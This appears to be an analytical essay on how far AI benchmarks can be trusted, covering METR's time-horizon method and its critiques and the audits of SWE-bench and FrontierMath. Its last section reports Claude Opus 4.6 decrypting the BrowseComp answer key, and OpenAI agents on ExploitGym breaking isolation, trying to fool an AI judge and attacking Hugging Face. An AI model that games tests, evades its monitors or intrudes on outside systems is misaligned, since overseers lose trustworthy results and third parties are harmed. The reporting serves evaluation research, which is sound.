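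*p*-horizon = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's *h* is 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. With an illustrative slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 719 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 71 minutes. The same runs can therefore give a horizon of about twelve hours or a little over an hour, depending on the success rate chosen. The formula also gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but METR doesn't report horizons at that level. One of the original paper's main authors explains in a METR post on the method's limits that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

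METR posts new measurements on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which links to the analysis code and the raw data. The data include the result of each run, the human time for the task, and whether METR measured that time or estimated it. The HCAST paper briefly describes each of its tasks, but only 34 of the 228 tasks in the whole suite are public in full.

### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

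The list of tasks and their lengths is enough to show how few tasks METR has at the lengths that matter most for the leading models. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, pointed out that these models' horizons had been between one and four hours that year, and that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range. Solving one more of them raises a model's success rate in that range by seven percentage points.

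The post also used the published results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose estimated horizon was 59 minutes even though it succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours. It failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the curve down, but there were only six of these, most of them cybersecurity contests.

HCAST's descriptions show which skills the tasks require, so a company could train its model on similar problems and lengthen its horizon. According to the post, companies already train heavily on cybersecurity and machine learning for commercial reasons, so their models may do better on these tasks than on other kinds of work. The post doesn't accuse any company of deliberately training to lengthen its horizon.

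The post's last argument was more ambitious but didn't hold up as well. The author could recover METR's exponential trend from each model's overall accuracy alone, and suspected that METR's choice of curve produced the trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied by fitting a deliberately crude straight line to each model's results. The error bars became huge, but the trend was still exponential. Another reader had found much the same using a method that assumes no particular curve and looks only at tasks close to the length in question. The author accepted that the choice of curve probably didn't matter much.

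According to the METR employee, the trend arises because the tasks' lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, while models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. This explanation is a reason to examine the tasks closely, and the count of 14 is still correct.

Two people in the discussion asked METR to add newer results to its public data. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1 and put the data for both versions in its repository. The new version has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. With the new version, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, one GPT-4 model's horizon fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR also changed its testing software, but it attributes most of the changes in results to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

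### A forecast that moved by nine years

With results for every task, outsiders can also test whether METR's conclusion depends on a particular group of tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* explains why the writer of one task distrusted some of the human times. He had recruited the person who tested his task, and METR paid both of them more if the reported time was longer. He trusted his own tester but thought the arrangement gave others a reason to exaggerate the times.

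He rebuilt METR's analysis and reproduced the headline trend. Removing every task whose length METR had only estimated made almost no difference. When he extended the trend, AI systems would still be able to do a month of human work before 2030, or before 2028 if he used only models since GPT-4o.

Next he kept only the tasks METR had marked as fully private, because models might have seen the others in training. The forecast jumped to mid-2039.

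Two of the paper's authors replied that a change this large would have made them rethink their whole approach. They suggested that the error came from dropping everything outside HCAST, including the SWAA tasks, which METR had also kept private. The SWAA tasks were the only ones shorter than a minute and the only ones the oldest models could do. Without them, he had no usable horizons for models before 2023 and had to fit a trend to two years of data instead of six.

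One author estimated how much this had reduced precision. Going from 170 tasks to 32 widens the error bars by a factor of about √(170/32), or 2.3. Cutting the period to a third makes the error in the slope about three times larger, which brings the total increase to a factor of about 6.9. When he ran METR's script on these tasks, using the trend since 2024, the 80% confidence interval for the forecast extended from early 2026 to mid-2047.

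The contributor restored the SWAA tasks and corrected a separate misunderstanding about the length of a month, which METR counts as 167 working hours, not 730 calendar hours. The forecast became mid-2030, or mid-2029 with only the newer models. He edited the post, left the old dates visible, and wrote that he should have shown METR the numbers before publishing.

This exchange shows why releasing item-level results is useful. If METR had published only the chart, he could have complained that the tasks were private but couldn't have tested whether that mattered. METR's researchers could also identify his mistake more easily because he was working from the same data.

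### Other curves through the same results

METR uses an S-shaped curve to describe how success falls with task length. The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed a simpler alternative, borrowed from survival analysis, in which the model has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of the task. A model that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks would then succeed on 81% of two-hour tasks, because it has to get through both hours without a fatal mistake.

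Gus Hamilton (2026) used METR's data to test a more flexible version, the Weibull curve, in which the risk can change as the task goes on. It can be written as:

P(success) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^κ)

If κ is 1, the risk of failure is constant, as Ord had assumed, and if it is below 1, the risk falls as the model gets further into a task. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this as evidence against a constant rate.

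Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better than METR's curve for seven models and worse for the other seven. The two curves are nearly identical for success rates between 20% and 80%, but they diverge at high reliability. In the Opus 4.6 example, a Weibull curve through the same 50% and 80% points puts the 99% horizon at about 8 seconds, compared with 20 seconds on METR's curve. At still higher reliability, Hamilton found that the horizons differed by a factor of ten or more. Telling the curves apart there would take more than 10,000 easy tasks, and METR has 228 tasks of all lengths. These data are therefore of very little use to anyone who needs an AI system to be right 999 times out of 1,000.

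Hamilton doesn't blame METR for its choice of curve, and notes that he could do the analysis only because METR had released its data for free. In a note for METR dated 20 March 2026, Alexander Barry fitted Hamilton's curve and about nine others, and linked to Hamilton's post. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

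Barry also tested how well each method predicted results he left out of the fitting. The Weibull curve did about as well as METR's. A version of METR's curve with a single slope for all models predicted best. Based on Barry's figures, this version gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes, more than three hours shorter than the published one.

Part of the reason is that METR's curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. It predicts almost certain success on short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Barry showed this by recalculating the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

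Forecasts are even less certain than the horizons. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* applied a statistical model from educational testing to estimate each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Four growth curves fitted METR's data about equally well. Models would reach a one-month horizon in about September 2028 with steady exponential growth, and in about November 2027 with accelerating growth. For a horizon of 125 years, a milestone some forecasters use, the dates are July 2032 with steady growth and December 2029 with accelerating growth.

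The same post claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Two tasks that take people an hour can differ greatly in difficulty, and the author thought METR's figures applied only to a task of typical difficulty for its length. A METR author replied that its curve is fitted to attempts at all the tasks of a given length, easy and hard, so this variation in difficulty already flattens the curve. The post's author conceded that he had misdescribed METR's method but still thought his estimate was defensible.

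A statistician who works with METR then presented a similar model, whose 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's. He suspected that the critic had treated measured and estimated human times the same way, although a field in METR's data distinguishes them. For a system that seems to have been Claude Opus 4.5, the critic's 80% horizon was 5 minutes and METR's was 42 minutes. None of these 80% figures deserves much weight.

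Outsiders have also used the data to study questions METR wasn't asking. People fail long tasks too, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* estimated the task length at which a model stops being more reliable than the human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The estimate is fragile because the success rates of models and humans both fall slowly with task length, so a slight change in either slope moves the point where the two curves cross a long way. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used the data to compare the cost of AI and human work, and disputed Ord's earlier calculation that the hourly cost of the leading models was rising exponentially.

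### The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in its own analysis. Its code was supposed to find the *h* and β that best fitted each model's results. In fact it was maximising something slightly different:

*C* × (fit to the results) − β², with *C* = 10

The subtracted term is a penalty. Statisticians use such penalties, a technique called regularization, to stop a model from following noise in the data too closely. Steep curves have a large β and therefore a large penalty, so the code produced curves that were a little too flat.

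The effect depended on how capable the model was. Nearly all the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the data mostly determine the upper part of its curve. METR has to extend the curve to find where it reaches 50%, which makes the horizon sensitive to small changes in slope. If a model succeeds on 82% of one-hour tasks, its success rate falls to 50% at about 12 hours with a slope of 0.6, but at about 9.9 hours with a slope of 0.65.

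The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The error had also made 50% horizons too short for weak models and 80% horizons too short for nearly all models. METR left the penalty in its code but raised *C* to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

METR's update log and Barry's note both describe the error without naming who found it. Outsiders had been able to inspect METR's analysis code since the original paper, but there is no public evidence that one of them found the error, and METR may well have found it itself. Rerunning the code would have repeated the error, so somebody had to read the code and ask why the penalty was there.

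Barry acknowledges that one clear mistake raises the worry that there are others, which was one reason he tested so many alternatives. Most of them lowered recent 50% horizons, though the estimates generally stayed within METR's very wide confidence intervals.

### Nathan Witkin's critique

The re-analyses above mostly take the human times as given. In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin argues that the data on those times is so poor that nobody should draw any conclusions from the chart.

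Most of his evidence comes from METR's own papers. The original version used 286 successful human attempts at 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task, by people METR had recruited mainly through its employees' professional contacts. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so they could earn more by working slowly, and only the fastest person on each task got a bonus for speed. On short tasks, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

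His best evidence is a small comparison that METR made using problems from its own software. METR's engineers, who knew the code, solved them 5 to 18 times faster than the outside professionals. If that pattern holds generally, a "five-hour task" might take the right expert an hour or less.

Witkin also used METR's public repository to look for contamination. He identified 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in the original version. Eleven had public solutions, and ten more had public questions. In addition, no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of attempts at the "messier" half of the longer tasks, the half that METR considered closer to real work.

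METR did not comment on these arguments before Witkin's article appeared. METR's post on the method's limits discusses several of the same problems without mentioning him. According to the post, the best engineers would indeed be faster, and different conventions for human times could change the horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. The post also describes an error in the opposite direction. METR ignores failed human attempts, and counting them would increase the measured task lengths.

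The two sides disagree less than it appears about the comparison with METR's engineers. METR tells readers on its web page to think of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new employee or a freelancer, not for somebody who already knows the project. Witkin is right that many people who share the chart ignore this, but that's a complaint about how people read it, and a newcomer's time is still a meaningful measure.

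Witkin's objection to the trend is more serious. If all the human times were three times too long, correcting them would shrink every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. But he argues that the error is probably larger for long tasks, where expertise saves more time, and that this would make progress look too fast. METR's author replies that task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error of this kind would barely affect the doubling time.

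METR's time horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, from March 2023, to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is about 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.6 months. If the estimated human times are right for GPT-4's tasks but five times too long for Opus 4.6's, a rough calculation gives only 5.4 doublings, or one every 6.5 months. This would cancel most of the apparent acceleration since the original paper, but growth would still be very fast. Tom Cunningham, a colleague quoted in METR's post, similarly says that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, since most of the long tasks have no measured human time.

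Witkin's contamination argument has since weakened. When Barry removed the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, and some went up. If memorised solutions explained much of the trend, the horizons should have fallen consistently.

In the comments at Transformer, which published the article, a reader suggested that the chart must contain some information. Witkin replied that it should not change anyone's mind at all, although he allowed that it was decent evidence that AI is getting better at software engineering. His dismissal seems too strong, because outsiders who changed the curve, the statistical method or the set of tasks have usually still found rapid growth. But none of them could change the human times, which are the target of Witkin's strongest criticism.

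### What outsiders still can't check

Claude Opus 4.6 was the big exception in Barry's test. Without the public tasks, its 50% horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few RE-Bench problems where it had done far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Between the two models, the score rose from 0% to 100% on one problem, from 25% to 100% on another, and from 25% to 86% on a third.

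One explanation is that Opus 4.6 had seen the public problems in training. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of them, and METR's own simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Barry thinks the scores are probably genuine, because Opus 4.6 is generally good at this kind of optimisation problem, and that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result. This is plausible, but outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training data to confirm that the scores are genuine.

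Other reasonable choices also change the result for Opus 4.6:

| Method | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | About 9 h |
| One slope for all models | About 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

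The adjustment for errors in the task lengths is the most speculative. Barry estimates that 80% of METR's guesses about task length are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks METR lists as longest are likely to be ones whose lengths it overestimated, since an overestimate moves a task up the list. Barry added artificial errors to the data, measured how much they lengthened the horizon, and extended that pattern backwards to guess what the horizon would be with perfect data. He warns readers not to rely on the exact numbers.

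Outsiders have little chance of improving on METR's time-horizon estimates. METR has measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. For the tasks with measured times, the growth-curve analysis could use only the average for each task, not the individual times, and its author said this made his uncertainty ranges too narrow. METR could release the individual times without revealing anything about the tasks' solutions.

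The private tasks may also contain faults that nobody outside METR can see. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could pass without doing the work. In the public data, a task with a broken scoring program looks the same as a task that is too hard. The HCAST contributor found one apparent error because he had written the task himself. METR's data listed the easy version as 18 hours long and the hard version as 10.

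As of August 2026, the latest addition to METR's page was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, on 8 May. The page had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Also on 8 May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, none of which is longer than about 30 hours. The best models now succeed at most of these tasks, so better statistics won't make these measurements reliable. METR is working on longer tasks, but they take a lot of work to write and even more to time, since somebody has to spend several days on each attempt.

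## Errors that audits found in SWE-bench and FrontierMath

If faults can go unnoticed in METR's private tasks, publishing a test set should get its faults found sooner, because anyone can check it. SWE-bench, a public set of programming tasks, and FrontierMath, an almost entirely private set of mathematics problems, allow a rough comparison. Audits found errors in a large share of the questions in both.

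Of the two benchmarks, only SWE-bench has served as safety evidence. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to do software engineering without human help was a key part of the "medium" level for model autonomy, which was then a risk category in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests for that level, so faulty tasks that made models look weaker could have contributed to a rating that was too low. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability rather than safety, but it is a useful comparison because so few people can see the questions in it.

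### How a SWE-bench task works

Each SWE-bench task starts from a problem that somebody reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and that the project's developers later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. That fix must pass two groups of tests that the model doesn't see. The first group failed before the developers' fix and passed afterwards, so it shows whether the model solved the problem. The second group passed both before and after, so it shows whether the model broke anything else.

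The weakness of this design is that the developers wrote the tests only to check their own fix. In one task, a user reports that a setting called "copy" has no effect. To pass, a model has to produce a warning in the exact words that the developers chose in a discussion it never sees, so a good fix with a differently worded warning fails.

In its 2024 post, OpenAI credits Tao Lin, who did not co-write the post, with first pointing out many of these faults. It also cites concurrent work by the developers of Agentless, an open-source coding system. SWE-bench had come out in 2023, so people found its main weakness fairly quickly.

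OpenAI then paid for a much larger review, in which 93 software developers examined 1,699 tasks. Three developers labelled each task, and OpenAI rejected it if any of them found a serious fault. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might fail a valid solution. Counting other faults, OpenAI rejected 68.3%. That left about 540 tasks, from which OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators picked 500 to form SWE-bench Verified.

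GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The new set has fewer long tasks, which explains some of the difference, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. A company that relied on the original set would have badly underestimated what GPT-4o could do.

OpenAI thought its filter was probably too strict, since an objection from one of the three reviewers was enough to remove a task. It published the annotations and the reviewers' instructions so that outsiders could check and dispute individual verdicts. It also warned that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training, because the projects' code was widely available online.

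### The audit of February 2026

The filter was not strict enough. By early 2026, the leading score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

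At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82, had serious faults:

- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests tries to import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. If a model gives its function any other name, the tests crash before they start.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra work that the description didn't mention. In one case, the developers had fixed three reported problems at once. The model gets only one of the three reports but has to pass tests for all of them.
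- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full set of 500; the 59.4% is their share of the audited tasks. If their tests rejected every correct solution, a model that solved the tasks honestly could not score above 83.6%. The leading model had already scored 80.9%, so only 2.7 of the remaining 19.1 percentage points would have been attainable.

The real limit is less exact because models sometimes pass these tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the description never mentioned. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the information that Django, the software being fixed, had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. A programmer who knew Django's history might also have guessed the parameter, but the task was supposed to measure bug-fixing ability.

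OpenAI audited only the tasks that o3 often failed, and did not check the other 362. This approach would usually find tests that were too strict, but would miss tests that accepted incomplete work, since models pass those. So 82 is the minimum number of flawed tasks in the whole set.

OpenAI separately looked for signs of contamination. It gave GPT-5 the tasks and their solutions, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns to test what they had memorized. For some tasks, each model reproduced the developers' fix or exact wording from the description. Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only a task's ID. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks each model had memorized, so readers can't tell how much memorization raised the scores. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro.

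Outsiders had meanwhile found problems with how people ran SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* summarises an analysis by Epoch AI, which also runs FrontierMath. Epoch found that using a different harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. It also noted that OpenAI had run only 477 of the 500 tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of technical trouble. A model that solves 70% of 477 tasks could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500.

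### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of them public. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of these tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark after about five months.

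The audit began with software that flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each task by running its code and reading models' failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This method found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the full set. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

The calculation for SWE-bench Verified doesn't work here. The agents counted 200 broken tasks and 531 sound ones, so if the broken tasks had rejected every correct solution, no model could have scored above 72.6%. The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count and at least 105 by the engineers' count.

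Some of these passes were probably incomplete fixes that passed because the tests were too lenient. The engineers considered lenient tests the main fault in 9.4% of the set, or about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all 69, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks with other faults, such as requirements missing from the description. It could have guessed the missing requirements, memorized them in training, or found them somewhere.

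According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

Another outside check, by the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), missed the broken tasks because its purpose was to make sure that CAIS's own test setup worked. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that CAIS reproduced OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4, and that it found and fixed several faults in Harbor, the software it used to run the tasks. The matching scores are good evidence that OpenAI's score was accurate, but they couldn't reveal the broken tasks because both organisations ran the same ones.

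### Who can see FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours, and sometimes days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and software checks the answer. Until June 2026 there were 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. Epoch has published 12 of them, along with its prompt, its code and logs of models attempting the public problems.

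OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but the public didn't learn this until December 2024, when the company announced that o3 had scored over 25% on it. Fortune (2025) reports that an Epoch AI contractor then complained that contributing mathematicians hadn't been told, and that Epoch apologised. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems and owns them. Epoch may test any company's model on them and publish the score, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers. Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, though it admits that it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

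Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the exact division before the correction:

| Private problems | OpenAI had the problem | OpenAI had the solution | Epoch withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 (290) | 290 | 237 | 53 solutions |
| Tier 4 (48) | 28 | 28 | 20 problems and their solutions |

If OpenAI's access had helped its models, they should have scored higher on the material it had. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the Tier 1 to 3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the others. On Tier 4, it scored 25% on the problems OpenAI had and 55% on the withheld ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the withheld groups are small and may differ in difficulty from the problems OpenAI had.

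The private set also allowed Epoch to test o3 independently. In April 2025 the released version scored about 10%, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported. OpenAI's earlier figure of over 25% came from a pre-release version and a different selection of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a better harness or more computing power. Outsiders could not tell how much each of these factors contributed to the gap.

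### How Epoch found the errors

Epoch found the first faults of 2026 in January, when it noticed issues with two Tier 4 problems while evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch could regrade the answers it had saved, and it found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had been right. The other had a mistake in the question, so Epoch had to correct it and run the better models again.

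Epoch also fixed a mistake in the wording of one of the ten public problems from Tiers 1 to 3. Several models had correctly answered the misstated version. The public set is labeled February 2025, which suggests that the mistake had been public for about 11 months.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were valid, but wanted people to check them thoroughly before it published new scores. A month later, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* listed 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch didn't say in its notices whether OpenAI, which had most of the solutions, had reported any of the errors.

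Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors in FrontierMath as "small but critical". All scores rose after the corrections, but the ranking of models stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the corrected version, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4.

Epoch corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on these tiers before the changes. If none of the 128 problems had accepted a correct answer, the highest possible score was about 57%.

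Epoch's announcement doesn't give the gain for any one model. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. That explanation is plausible. The scores correspond to 17 of the 48 old private problems and about 29 of the 41 that remain, a gain of about 12. Epoch corrected 12 problems in Tier 4, and if GPT-5.5 newly solved about seven of them, that would account for most of the gain. The corrections could explain all of it only if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before and solved all 12 afterwards, so luck or different test settings may have contributed too.

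The same post reports that earlier human reviews had suggested errors in about one problem in 20. If so, those reviews underestimated the error rate by a factor of eight, even though specialists had written and vetted every problem.

### Did publication help?

| Test set | Access | Released | Main audit | Share with faults | What led to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Public | 2023 | August 2024 | 68% of the tasks reviewed, by a strict standard | OpenAI wanted to use it for risk ratings |
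| SWE-bench Verified | Public | August 2024 | February 2026 | At least 16% | Scores had levelled off |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 public tasks | 2025 | July 2026 | About 30% | The faults in SWE-bench Verified |
| FrontierMath | 12 public problems | November 2024 | May to June 2026 | 42% | No stated reason; testing had exposed faults in January |

SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months before anyone published a full account of its faults. For FrontierMath, which was kept private, it took 19 months. These dates give little support to the idea that publishing a dataset is enough to get its errors found. But the comparison covers very few datasets, and an error in research mathematics is probably harder to spot than a badly written software test, so it doesn't show that publication is useless.

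Money and motive seem to have mattered more. The audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 expert reviews (six for each of 138 tasks), and few outsiders would pay for that. OpenAI had a reason to pay because it was using the scores to make decisions about its own models. Better AI models made the later audits cheaper. In 2026, OpenAI and Epoch both used models to find suspicious questions for people to check, and an outsider can now do the same with any public test set.

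Publication made a much bigger difference to what outsiders could do with the results. Tao Lin and the developers of Agentless could look for faults in SWE-bench without anyone's permission. OpenAI sells coding models, so its verdict on a coding test deserves some suspicion, but readers can open the "get_annotation" task and see that the required name is missing from the description. Anyone with a model's item-level results can also remove tasks they consider broken and recalculate its score.

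Outsiders can inspect 12 of the FrontierMath problems. For the other 326, they have to rely on Epoch's claim that the old versions were wrong and the new ones are right. A rival developer whose model fails one of these can't check whether the problem is faulty, while OpenAI can check much of the set. Even a mathematician who promised to keep the problems secret would need OpenAI's permission to see the ones it owns.

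## What can go wrong when test material is public

Publishing a test lets outsiders check it for faults, but the models being tested may also be able to find it. This was a minor worry when models could only answer from memory. Evaluators now give them web browsers, programming tools and sometimes days to work, and in 2026 models used these to try to obtain the material behind two tests.

### How Claude Opus 4.6 reached the BrowseComp answers

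BrowseComp is an OpenAI test of 1,266 questions that require a model to search the web for hard-to-find facts. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 answered 86.8% of them correctly. On 6 March Anthropic revised the model's system card and lowered the score to 86.6%, because an improved cheating detector flagged 11 questions that the model solved in an unintended way.

In at least one case, according to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in an intergovernmental organisation's database of AI incidents, Opus 4.6 inferred that it was taking a test, identified the test as BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key. The entry's text is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for the details. The card confirms the 11 flagged questions but doesn't distinguish decrypted answers from other kinds of leak.

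Anthropic added to its list of blocked websites and ran the 11 questions again without the leaks. Opus 4.6 still got eight right, so the correction lowered its score by three questions, or 0.24 percentage points. Those scores came from a setup in which one model delegates searches to others. With a single model, the detector found three more cases, which Anthropic marked as wrong without rerunning them. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-model setup.

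The same detector flagged 11 questions for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and this time the model passed only five of them on the rerun. Anthropic lowered its score from 82.62% to 82.07%, a loss of seven questions, although the rerun accounts for only six. The discrepancy is trivial, but readers can spot it only because Anthropic published the counts.

None of these corrections changes the estimates of the models' search ability much, but they show that keeping a test out of the training data isn't enough if the model can look up the answers during the test. Filters also miss some cases. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, Anthropic blocked certain websites, had another Claude model read every transcript, and checked the suspicious ones by hand. An improved detector later found three cases that these measures had missed. Anthropic published the list of sites it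 blocked for that exam, which helps other evaluators repeat the test but also shows readers where to look for leaked answers.

### What OpenAI's agents wanted from Hugging Face

The second case did much more damage. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws in widely used software (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, *ExploitGym*, 2026). The model gets a description of a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack on a test machine. It proves success by retrieving a secret code, called a flag. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt to check that the model used the intended flaw instead of a shortcut.

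OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research.

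The ExploitGym paper had been public since 11 May, according to Willison. The agents cited it in their messages as confirmation of how the test generates its flags, and within hours they could produce the right flag for any task without attacking anything. They had also learned from the paper that a judge would read their records, so they expected to fail if they submitted a flag obtained that way.

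OpenAI hadn't switched the judge on, so, as Wijk and colleagues point out, the agents could have got a perfect score just by submitting the flags. Instead, the agents spent days looking for ways to fool the judge.

OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July, in findings it called preliminary, that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. Hugging Face, in a timeline quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, similarly inferred that the agent expected to find reference solutions there and was trying to cheat. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* also says that the models hacked the company to steal the answers.

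Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked. Many believed their tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no solution to steal, and they already had a way to produce the flags. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs would reveal what the judge looked for. But the agent that started the search for Hugging Face passwords wanted a restricted dataset of attempts at a similar test, CyberGym, and another hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be running the ExploitGym test machines.

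This explanation is better supported than the earlier ones because the investigators had about 1,300 records that included the agents' reasoning. But they had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had lied.

Publication of the paper was not to blame for the attack. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets can't be attacked through the intended flaw, which gave agents with those tasks a strong reason to cheat. Some agents also had enough budget to run for days. They got into Hugging Face partly with working credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet. They also took over a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that a customer had rented from the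 cloud company Modal. Modal's technology chief told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that the customer had left it open to anyone. Making an evaluation easier to check doesn't require exposing credentials or leaving a sandbox open.

If the investigators are right about the motive, the agents were also looking for scoring details that weren't public. Keeping those details secret didn't stop the agents from looking for them, and may have led them to look harder.

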